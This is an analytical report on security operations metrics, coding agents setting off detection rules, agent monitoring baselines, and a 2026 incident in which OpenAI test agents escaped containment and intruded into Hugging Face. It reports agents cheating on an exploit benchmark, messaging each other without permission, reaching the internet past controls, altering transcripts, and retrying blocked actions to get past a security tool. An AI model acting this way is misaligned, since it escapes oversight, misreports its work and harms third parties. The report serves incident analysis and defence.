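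Intezer, which sells AI alert investigation, tried to measure how many real threats security teams miss by ignoring low-severity alerts. Its software investigated more than 25 million alerts of every severity from its own customers. Schonberg (2026), a product marketing manager at Intezer, reports in *Alert fatigue is costing you* that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert rated low-severity or informational. On endpoints (devices such as laptops and servers), the share was nearly 2%. Schonberg calculates that a typical company with 450,000 alerts a year misses about 50 real threats, or one a week, because it never investigates the alerts they triggered.

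The published accounts mix up two percentages. The earlier figure is a share of incidents, but Schonberg also writes that 1.9% of low-severity endpoint alerts were real incidents, which is a share of alerts. A later article in The Hacker News gets 54 threats by taking 1% of 450,000, but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. The 54 makes sense only as 1% of about 5,400 confirmed incidents.

The two readings lead to opposite advice on whether to drop low-severity alerts. Suppose that 300,000 of the 450,000 alerts are low-severity. If 54 of them are real, an analyst has to open about 5,600 to find one, which at 20 minutes each takes well over a year, so dropping them is defensible. If 1.9% are real, finding one means opening only about 53, roughly a day's work for the three-person team, and dropping them is reckless. The first reading also implies that the severity labels put 99% of incidents in the higher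 categories, a rather good result for the ranking that Intezer criticises.

Errors by the software could also account for much of the finding. Intezer claims 98% accuracy for its verdicts and passed fewer than 2% of alerts to a human. On 450,000 alerts, 98% accuracy means 9,000 wrong verdicts a year. If one in a hundred of those errors was a harmless low-severity alert classed as a threat, there would be 90 false threats, more than the 54 real ones supposedly missed.

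Intezer's memory scans are better evidence, because they look for malicious code that is running. The company scanned the memory of devices behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. The customers' security software had already marked 51% of these as "mitigated". A SOC that closes mitigated alerts automatically would have missed those infections, whatever the severity of the alert. The result still comes from Intezer's scanner on its customers' devices, and the 82,000 alerts are a small and probably unrepresentative part of the 25 million.

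### Raising coverage without investigating more

A team that has to meet a coverage target can do so without opening one more alert. The SOC that investigates 54 of 100 alerts a day has these options:

| What the team does | Alerts raised | Recorded as investigated | Really investigated | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts honestly | 100 | 54 | 54 | 54% |
| Closes the other 46 in bulk as "likely false positive" | 100 | 100 | 54 | 100% |
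| Turns off a rule that raises 40 alerts a day | 60 | 54 | 54 | 90% |
| Does both | 60 | 60 | 54 | 100% |

Turning off a rule does more lasting harm than closing alerts in bulk. An alert closed in bulk stays on file, where an investigator can find it after a breach. A rule that is off raises no alerts, so the threats it misses lower the detection rate rather than the share of alerts investigated. In Prophet's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents had turned off a rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts.

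Removing a rule that never leads to an escalation can be good engineering, as Kohgadai points out. But a rule will also never lead to an escalation if nobody opens its alerts, so a team should investigate a sample of them before turning the rule off.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises against reporting ticket counts outside the SOC. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* that analysts judged on how many tickets they close, or how fast, have a reason to dismiss alerts as false positives. He would report only the time a SOC takes to detect and respond to attacks.

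To see how well such measures track an analyst's value, Gwavava and Morin's *Mismatched SOCs* ranked the 11 student analysts of a university SOC on closing speed, number of tickets, severity of tickets and time spent on false positives, then compared the ranking with ratings by the SOC's manager. The two rankings had almost no correlation. One analyst came joint second on the ticket measures and ninth with the manager, while another came tenth on the ticket measures and second with the manager. A manager who saw only the ticket figures would therefore have picked out different people. The study is small, and the manager rated qualities such as curiosity and teamwork, so it does not show that the fast analysts reached wrong verdicts.

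### Two checks on a coverage figure

One way to check reported coverage is to have an experienced analyst reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first verdict. This works well for finding out whether anyone investigated the alerts at all. If 30 of 100 sampled alerts show no sign that anybody looked at the evidence, a reported coverage of 100% is really about 70%.

Random samples are much weaker at finding missed attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose the team re-examines 100 of the 1,380 alerts it closed in bulk last month, which takes three analysts almost two full days. If it finds no real threats, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the 1,380 were real, which could still mean some 40 missed threats. If one closed alert in a thousand is real, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including a real one.

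The other check is to plant test events and see whether anyone responds. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into a SOC to measure its performance. Chismon recommends red teams, which attack covertly, and purple teams, in which attackers and defenders work together. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* reports that he finds red teams more realistic but thinks purple teams often give better value, because the time saved on staying hidden can go into testing more kinds of attack. However, if the aim is to find out whether anyone is looking, the analysts should not be told about the test, because they will watch more closely if they know.

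A planted event has to pass through the same steps as a real one. If a company plants 20 events and gets a correct response to nine within the deadline, its overall response rate is 45%. Closing alerts in bulk cannot raise that figure, and turning off rules lowers it if the planted events depend on those rules. Twenty events give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 68%. The result also applies only to the kinds of event planted, so a test that uses only dramatic attacks doesn't measure how the company handles low-severity alerts.

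### Whether AI triage counts as investigation

AI triage could remove the limit of 54 alerts a day. The systems tested in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) each start from a single alert, search a live database of security logs for evidence and decide whether a human should see the alert, much as a junior analyst would. If the system also records its verdict and reasons, the alert counts toward alert coverage, unlike an alert that a fixed rule closes.

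Measuring the share of alerts investigated is also useful in practice. A team that opens 54% of alerts at random and judges 90% of them correctly will catch about 49% of the real threats that raise an alert. An AI system that examines every alert and catches 60% of those threats does better, even though it judges individual alerts less accurately. A good severity ranking would improve the team's result, but the company could still give the AI system the 46% of alerts that no human would open.

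The argument against having AI investigate alerts is that few companies know how good its verdicts are. Among the AI users in Prophet's 2026 survey, 30% said the verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, 44% said 70% to 89%, and 22% said 50% to 69%. Even a high match rate doesn't show that a system catches attacks. If one alert in a hundred is real, a system that dismisses every alert agrees with a perfect analyst 99% of the time and misses every attack. The share of real attacks the system dismisses is more useful to know, but finding it requires planted events or cases with a known answer. Only 32% of AI users tested their systems on labelled data or in red-team exercises, and 19% relied on accuracy figures from the vendor.

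In the same survey, 57% of the AI users require a human to review every verdict before closing the alert. This helps only if the reviewer looks at the evidence. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, a summary by the survey's sponsor, describes an analyst who trusts a tool as a bigger risk than a bad tool. If the analyst approves the verdict after reading only a confidently worded summary, the investigation is no better than the AI's.

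In an early 2026 survey of roughly 200 SOCs, reported by CyberSensus, 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% good value and 71% some or none. According to the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. These results are weak evidence about what current systems can do, because they probably reflect poor integration as much as poor verdicts by the AI, and the models have improved considerably since.

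Companies should count AI triage as investigation, but report it separately from human work, with a measured miss rate for the AI. For example, a company might report that of 3,000 alerts received in June, analysts investigated 400, an AI system investigated 2,300 and fixed rules closed 300. It might add that the AI system escalated 17 of 20 planted attacks. The company should also check which three attacks the system missed. An AI system tends to repeat a mistake on similar alerts, so if all three attacks were of the same kind, the system may dismiss that kind every time.

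## Alerts set off by coding agents in companies

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor often work on a developer's computer, where they run commands, install software and open network connections. Security vendors wrote many of their detection rules to catch intruders who do the same things, so the agents set off those rules. Intezer, which sells AI alert investigation, found that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026 and that nearly all of them were false positives.

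### What Intezer counted

Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers and found that roughly 73,000, or 0.43%, were related to AI. Besides alerts about coding agents, these include alerts about employees connecting ChatGPT to a company account and phishing emails that use an AI company's name.

Intezer's researchers sorted the 73,000 by the activity behind each alert:

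| Class | Definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk | A genuine exposure without a break-in, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

Noise and risks account for 99.9% of the alerts and real attacks for 0.02%. The remainder may be due to rounding. Fishbein reports that companies' own agents carried out none of the confirmed attacks. They were phishing emails that used AI brand names as bait, which criminals could also have sent to a company with no agents. The boundary between the classes is not always clear, though. Fishbein's examples of real attacks include a case in which Cursor copied the memory of a running process, a known way to steal passwords, probably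 while trying to fix a bug.

Intezer's software had already handled the same alerts as they arrived. It judged 79.8% of them benign. It closed 81.7% automatically, escalated 5.4% to a human analyst and flagged the rest for follow-up. So it closed at least 1.9% of the alerts, about 1,400, without judging them benign. It also escalated fewer alerts than the researchers later classed as risks or attacks, so at least 300 of those did not go straight to an analyst.

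The growth figure is less certain than the classification. Fishbein applies the 685% increase both to the number of AI-related alerts and to their share of all alerts, and both can be right only if the total number of alerts stayed flat. Intezer also took on new customers during the period, which would have raised the number of AI-related alerts even if no company had used more agents. Fishbein also mentions an 18-fold rise in six months, but the 685% figure is more reliable because it covers only the months when reporting was stable across regions.

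A large number of mostly harmless alerts gives companies a reason to buy Intezer's product. In June, Intezer (2026) advertised a service that gives Claude, Codex and Cursor access to what it learns from automatically investigating every alert. Still, a company trying to frighten its customers would be unlikely to report that their agents had carried out no attacks. That finding covers only actions that raised an alert, so it can't rule out harmful actions that triggered no rule.

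### Why ordinary agent work looks like an attack

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of data from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Among the rules that block an action, those against stealing credentials made up 56.2% of the hits from AI agents, counted by the number of computers affected. Rules against running suspicious programs made up another 28.8%. The examples from Sophos and Fishbein show how this happens:

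| What the agent did | Likely purpose | What an intruder would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code used an add-on that decrypted browser credentials | Automating a browser session | Stealing passwords |
| Codex tried to download a program with tools built into Windows | Installing Python from its official site | Fetching malware without bringing any tools |
| Codex started a script and looked for a free network port on the same computer | Running a project the developer was working on | Giving an outsider remote control |
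| An AI code editor opened a tunnel from the computer to the public internet | Letting the developer reach a program from outside | Keeping a way back in |

The last of these is a security risk even though nobody meant any harm, because outsiders might find the tunnel.

Agents also persist when a security tool stops them. In the Python case, Sophos blocked Codex's first attempt at 06:47:35, and a second later Codex tried the same tool with a different destination for the file. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, then switched to another Windows tool, which Sophos also blocked. Security staff used to regard such switching as a sign of a human attacker, since a simple script would have given up. Blocking one action also does not contain an agent, because it may keep looking for an action that no rule covers.

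An agent on a developer's computer normally uses the developer's credentials, so the log attributes its actions to the developer. The same log entry could therefore come from the developer, the agent, an intruder with a stolen password, or an intruder who has tricked the agent into running the command. If an analyst called the developer and they denied running the command, that used to suggest that someone had taken over the computer. Now the developer may not know what the agent did.

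Companies often cannot tell AI agents from humans, judging by the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent From Human*. In its survey, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need. Companies also struggle to reconstruct what agents did, according to a Palo Alto Networks survey that Pogorelec covers in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026). Fishbein suggests running agents in a container or virtual machine, a closed-off environment with limited access. This keeps the agent away from the developer's saved passwords and makes its actions easier to recognise.

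### From 60% coverage to 8%

A 685% rise means 7.85 times the original volume. Suppose a team received 100 agent alerts in February and investigated 60 of them. By June it would receive 785. If it could still investigate only 60, its alert coverage would fall from 60% to 7.6%. It would have to investigate 471 to keep coverage at 60%.

If 5.8% of the alerts are genuine risks in both months and the team picks alerts at random, it finds three or four risks each month, but the number it misses rises from about two to 42.

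The drop to 8% assumes that the team sets aside a fixed amount of time for agent alerts. Most SOCs work from a single queue, where agent alerts are still a small part of the total. With 80,000 alerts of all kinds in February, 685 extra agent alerts would lower overall coverage from 60% to only about 59.5%. But agent alerts rose by an average of 67% a month from February to June. Four more months at that rate would take them from about 1% of the queue to about 7%, and most of the increase would be noise.

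### Turning rules off or tuning them

If the team could remove exactly the 94.1% that is noise, only 46 of June's 785 alerts would remain, and it could investigate all of them. Fishbein therefore recommends adjusting the noisiest old rules before adding new ones. The difficulty is that every adjustment can also hide something real:

| Change | Alerts it removes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the rule off for everyone | All alerts from the rule | Any intruder who uses the technique |
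| Exempt everything a named agent does | All alerts from the rule about that agent | An attacker who controls the agent, and the agent's own mistakes |
| Exempt one known command when a named agent runs it | Alerts on that command | A malicious action that fits the same pattern |

Turning a rule off is the easiest option and usually the worst. Exempting an agent could also hide an attack, though it seems much safer because the rule still applies to everyone else. Fishbein describes a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. The attacker's code ran freely because a developer had started a coding agent with its permission prompts off. A security tool that exempts the agent could treat such code as the agent's normal work.

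Agents running without permission prompts are both the main security risk in Intezer's data and the largest single source of false positives. Exempting all of them from alerts would remove many false positives, but probably also many of the 5.8% of alerts that matter. For one rule that these agents often trigger, only 37% of the alerts were benign, compared with 77% to 99% for the noisiest rules.

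The right choice varies even within that range. If 99% of a rule's alerts are benign, an analyst has to open about 100 to find one that isn't, which takes about 33 hours at 20 minutes per alert. If 77% are benign, the analyst has to open only four or five, which takes about an hour and a half.

Sophos adjusted a rule more than five years old that had begun to fire on the way agents format their commands. It thinks other rules should keep firing, including the one against decrypting browser credentials, because the action is risky whoever starts it. This seems right, and it means some "false positives" are reasons to change how the agent works. Fishbein also advises security teams to search for agents running with their prompts turned off instead of waiting for an alert.

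### Behavioural baselines

A detection rule looks for a particular action, whereas a behavioural baseline describes what an agent normally does, so that a tool can flag departures from it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes some of the more detailed instructions, in AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* and AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*. The procedure has five steps:

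1. Choose metrics that suit the agent. For a coding agent these might be the number of commands it runs and how often it submits code. For a customer-support agent, they might be emails sent and how often it looks up records across customers.
2. Record those metrics for two to four weeks of normal operation.
3. Set a band around the normal values. AWS's monitoring service calculates the band from past data and raises an alarm when a metric leaves it.
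4. Send each kind of anomaly to a different place. AWS recommends automated investigation for performance problems, human review for changes in behaviour, and immediate escalation for anything related to security.
5. Update the baseline as the agent's work changes, weekly for an agent still under development and monthly or less often for a stable one.

The width of the band that counts as normal largely determines the number of false alarms. Suppose a coding agent runs 200 commands on an average day, with a standard deviation of 30. A band of two standard deviations runs from 140 to 260, and a band of three runs from 110 to 290. If the daily counts follow a normal distribution, a harmless day falls outside the narrower band 4.6% of the time and outside the wider one 0.27% of the time. A company that tracks five metrics for each of 500 such agents makes 2,500 checks a day, so it would get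 about 114 false alarms a day with the narrower band and seven with the wider one. Three analysts who can together investigate 54 alerts a day could not keep up with the alarms from the narrower band.

Wider bands miss more anomalies, and some would go undetected at any reasonable width. Deleting a database may take a single command, which hardly changes a daily count of 200 commands. If an agent has copied customer records to the wrong server since its first day, its baseline includes the copying, so it wouldn't trigger an alert.

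Updating the baseline can also hide gradual growth. If an agent's activity grows by 5% a week and the company updates the baseline every week to match, the growth may never raise an alarm, even though the agent is doing more than 12 times as much after a year. AWS presents baselines as a way to catch gradual drift, but they can do this only if they change more slowly than the agent's activity. A company can guard against missing such growth by keeping the original baseline and comparing the agent's activity with it from time to time.

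Many companies have not yet reached these problems. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports a November survey by the security firm Abnormal AI in which 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at doing so. Roughly half said they maintained baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins.

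These self-ratings are inconsistent. About 72% of respondents considered their organisations better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people, even though fewer kept baselines for such accounts. The 46% figure is more believable, since respondents had little reason to understate their abilities, but Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the problem. One security chief in Pogorelec's account described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. An agent created for a single job has no history to compare with, so the company would need a baseline for the type of job instead.

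### How many agents companies monitor

A baseline also requires the company to monitor the agent. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reports that 47% of agents at large US and UK firms are not actively monitored or secured. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) dates the survey of 750 senior technology leaders to February. The figure suggests that about 53% of agents are monitored, but some press coverage gives 53% as the share that is *not* monitored, so someone may have swapped the two. Gravitee's wording also combines monitoring with security, and an agent could have one without the other. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate that these firms monitor about half of their agents.

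Survey figures for monitoring coverage may be too high, because respondents can only count the agents they know about. In an April survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems. If a company monitors 53 of its 100 known agents and has another 50 that nobody has listed, it monitors only about 35% of its agents.

Response times for agents are just as hard to establish. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) covers a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security vendor Trellix. The officers estimated that their companies took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. The estimate covers careless and malicious employees as well as AI, and respondents attributed only 28% of incidents to AI or other autonomous systems. It also leaves out incidents that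 nobody found. If the estimate is roughly right for agents, the Codex run that Sophos recorded would have ended hours before anyone noticed it.

### What cloud products leave to the customer

AWS and Google Cloud both sell tools that detect anomalous agents. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* and Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* and *Use Agent Platform Threat Detection* describe what each tool covers.

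| Product | What it provides once active | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDuty AI Protection (AWS) | Collects records of calls to AI models on AWS, learns what is normal for each account and flags unusual calls | The customer must switch it on, and detecting malicious prompts requires a second product |
| Agent Anomaly Detection (Google) | Analyses an agent's reasoning, tool use and sessions for signs of misuse or rogue behaviour | The customer must request access and enable it for each agent, which must run on Google's platform and meet several technical conditions |
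| Agent Platform Threat Detection (Google) | Looks for malicious programs, remote-control connections and attempts to break out of the agent's container | On by default, but it covers no agent in a project where the customer has left a required interface off |

GuardDuty's baseline covers how an account calls AI models, so it alone would not show that a coding agent had read a developer's passwords. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection covers more of what an agent does, but it monitors offline, which avoids slowing the agent down.

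Google's use of the word "monitored" could also mislead a manager. Agent Anomaly Detection automatically lists every eligible agent as monitored, but it doesn't analyse an agent's records until the customer enables detection for that agent. Ineligible agents never appear on the list. If a company had 100 agents, of which 40 were eligible and 10 enabled, the product would list 40 as monitored but cover only 10% of the company's agents.

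The tools report what they detect as findings, which are alerts in a console. Google's instructions for reviewing a finding begin with someone opening the findings page. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty AI-powered investigations accelerate threat response (Preview)* (2026) announces a feature that automatically examines a finding alongside 90 days of related activity and, within minutes, gives an assessment with a confidence score. That could remove much of the wait in the queue, but the customer still has to decide what happens next.

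Each agent needs an owner who can explain what it was supposed to be doing. Without one, an analyst may have no quick way to learn whether an unusual action was part of the agent's task. Companies differ on which team is responsible. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey on telling agents from humans, 28% of respondents said security leads on agents' identity and access, 21% said development or engineering, and 19% said IT.

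Each kind of alert also needs a deadline and a route to a person or an automated process. The customer has to build the equivalent of AWS's fourth step for its own teams, including for alerts that arrive at night.

Someone must also have the authority to isolate an agent. AWS's containment guidance recommends automating isolation above a chosen severity. The system first saves the agent's memory and active sessions for investigators, then blocks every request from the agent's account, and finally notifies other systems that depend on the agent. Stopping the program is not enough, because someone could restart it with the same permissions. If the agent shares a developer's account, blocking that account also locks out the developer, which is another reason to give agents their own accounts.

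Automatic isolation can disrupt work when the alarm is false. In the earlier example with the wider band, isolating an agent at every alarm would interrupt about seven harmless agents a day. It makes more sense to reserve automatic isolation for serious security anomalies, and to let the analyst on duty isolate an agent in other cases without first getting the owner's permission. AWS suggests requiring more than one person to approve switching the agent back on.

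AWS also advises customers to test the isolation procedure every quarter. The test should start with a planted anomaly, because triggering the isolation directly only confirms that the mechanism works.

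## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face intrusion

Most alerts about coding agents come from ordinary work that looks like an attack, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a real one. They escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about two and a half days. A week later, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, although in late May one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission.

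### Who saw what, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help.

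METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

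Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report, and all times are in UTC. The intrusion's end time comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes an account Hugging Face released on 27 July.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to an internal OpenAI server that was there to supply software | No known observer |
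| 12 May | Left a message on the server asking other agents for a missing file | No known observer |
| Late May | Used the server as a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw both, with no known follow-up |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the scan to the test and advised that it need not stop |
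| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders opened a security incident, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No known observer |
| 11–13 July | Entered Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access by 14:14 on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
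| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced its involvement |

The agents left records from the start, and OpenAI could later date many of their actions to the minute. However, METR found that agents had altered roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to show a different command from the one they ran. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but METR describes all the alterations as small, and they are unlikely to have shifted any date in the table.

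### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents first extracted data from one of the company's production servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. They last acted at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. If "this week" began on Monday, Hugging Face's dwell time was between 43 and 58 hours.

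Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and credits this system with connecting the signals that exposed the attack, but the system was slow to get staff's attention. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a post for a security company, draws on the later Hugging Face account and reports that the system had recognised the attack but did not raise the alert's priority or page the staff on call. noze interprets the same account differently, writing that the signals were never connected while the attack was running. Hugging Face's own statement fits Hatagale's version better, and both versions agree that the alert's priority stayed too low. Neither says how long the delay was. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend made the delay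 worse.

On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On either date, the two companies were discussing the intrusion at least three days before they realised where it came from.

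OpenAI describes no alert of its own between 5 and 19 July, a period that covers the whole attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says that attack played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and that it had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

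If the agents had not touched OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out about the attack. Hugging Face had the server's address and could eventually have traced the attack, but no source gives the date it found the address.

### Two clocks for one incident

Dwell time ends when the responsible organisation detects the anomaly. An organisation has detected an anomaly only when someone has correctly judged that it needs a response and that judgement has reached somebody who can act on it. In late May, people at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but they had only observed the anomaly, so dwell time continued.

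This case therefore needs two measures of dwell time, one ending when anyone at the company sees the behaviour and the other when someone who understands it can stop it.

| Start | Until the first observation, late May | Until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| First file on the server, 20 April | about 5 weeks | 90 days |
| First message to other agents, 12 May | about 2 weeks | 68 days |
| First internet access through the server, 26 May | a few days at most | 54 days |
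| First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | observed about 6 weeks before | 8 days |

The most sensible start date for dwell time is 12 May. A stray file on a server could be an accident, but a message asking other agents for help was clearly outside what an agent working alone should do. Dwell time is about 14 days on the first clock, the same as Mandiant's median for 2025, and 68 days on the second. The difference of seven to eight weeks is the time OpenAI lost after somebody had already seen the problem, and calculating it requires both clocks.

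The known start date also moved earlier as more facts came out. Before the August report, The Decoder wrote that "at least a week" had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation. That lower bound was correct but far too low, since 13 weeks passed between the first file on 20 April and 20 July.

The later date seems a better point to stop the second clock than 5 July, though there is a case for the earlier one. The responders on 5 July had the authority to act, and they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. If that ended the incident, the July attack was a new one, which began when agents reached the internet again on 8 July and lasted eleven and a half days before the next alert. But the responders had dealt with a compromised server, and the agents' behaviour had not changed. The rebuilt server came online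 at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents were using it to reach the internet less than 47 hours later.

The remaining intervals are these:

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First observation, late May | First security incident opened, 5 July | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Alert, 19 July at 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the test, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes (response time) |
| Alert, 19 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | about 1 day (notification delay) |
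| First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| First use of a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials, 13 May | OpenAI tells Hugging Face about that use | open |

The last row covers earlier activity, and OpenAI has found no evidence linking it to the July intrusion. On 13 May an agent searched Hugging Face with a login token that its owner had accidentally made public, and on 26 May other agents used six such tokens to create content there. OpenAI disclosed this in August, but its report gives no date for notifying Hugging Face or the tokens' owners.

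Alert coverage would have looked excellent throughout, because staff investigated all three alerts that OpenAI describes (27 June, 5 July and 19 July). The late-May observation wouldn't count, because no alert prompted it. Alert coverage also doesn't measure the weaknesses in the response, which were a wrong decision on 27 June and the absence of any alert during the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why the observation went no further

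OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the technical report, explains that nobody yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containment and alignment. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know that the message board existed. The technical report adds that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising this behaviour may take several specialist teams.

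OpenAI's handling of a more familiar problem supports this explanation. On 5 July its responders found that agents had exploited a flaw in the server's software, and by the next day the responders had reported the flaw to the software's maker. Security teams have an established procedure for software flaws, but OpenAI apparently had none for agents leaving each other notes.

The events of 27 June are harder to explain this way. OpenAI's report says that responders linked the network scan to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other systems. This description may include things OpenAI learned later. Taken literally, though, it means on-call staff knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of the next incident did not. The report gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue.

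OpenAI's two documents also differ on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post says they "should have". In the post, OpenAI also admits weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

Critics put more weight on the failure to act than on hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says that its teams failed to raise the alarm in May. In a letter of 2 September to the head of Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) writes that OpenAI's team saw the unauthorised communication but that "its significance was not escalated". Anthropic had begun searching its own test transcripts two days after OpenAI's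 disclosure, and Casar asks whether anyone there was responsible for reviewing the network logs of its tests.

The same question applies to OpenAI. Its documents do not show which team made the observation, or whether that team told anyone else or wrote anything down. The team may have thought the observation too minor to report, in which case a clearer reporting route would help. Or it may have reported the observation to someone who did nothing, in which case the company would also need a deadline for whoever receives the report. No outside investigator has settled the matter, because METR's review excluded the events in training before 26 June and OpenAI's own handling of the incident.

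OpenAI also points to a gap in its monitoring, since AI monitors were reading the reasoning of many of its agents but not of those taking this test. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI made them better at spotting this kind of behaviour during the investigation, so the result probably overstates how well they work. A day's warning is also much less than the six weeks that the observation in late May could have given.

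Acting on that observation might not have prevented the intrusion. Agents got around the July repairs within two days, so they could well have got around repairs made in May. But according to Willison's timeline, OpenAI started training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, about two weeks after the observation. This appears to be the model that later led the attack, and it trained while the message board was in use. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs used to produce that model. Closing the message board and looking for similar behaviour before 11 June would have given the model less opportunity to learn it.

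### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert, but took ten days to fully contain the models. By 20 July it had blocked new runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the family of research models was shut down, and had locked away their weights, the files that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed because the version was little used.

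The company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. When it published its report on 26 August, some research was slowly resuming, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still paused.

Under its new escalation rule, OpenAI pages responders at any hour for the most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure about one of these alerts.

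OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, so a pause should come within an hour of the flag. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come by 13:03, before the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys at 14:43 and took control of an underlying machine at 15:59.

The rule's effect depends on which alerts count as severe. A network scan like the one on 27 June might not count, and then the 30-minute limit would not apply. The rule could also interrupt many experiments if false positives are common and staff cannot resolve them in time. OpenAI has not published a false positive rate for these alerts. It is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

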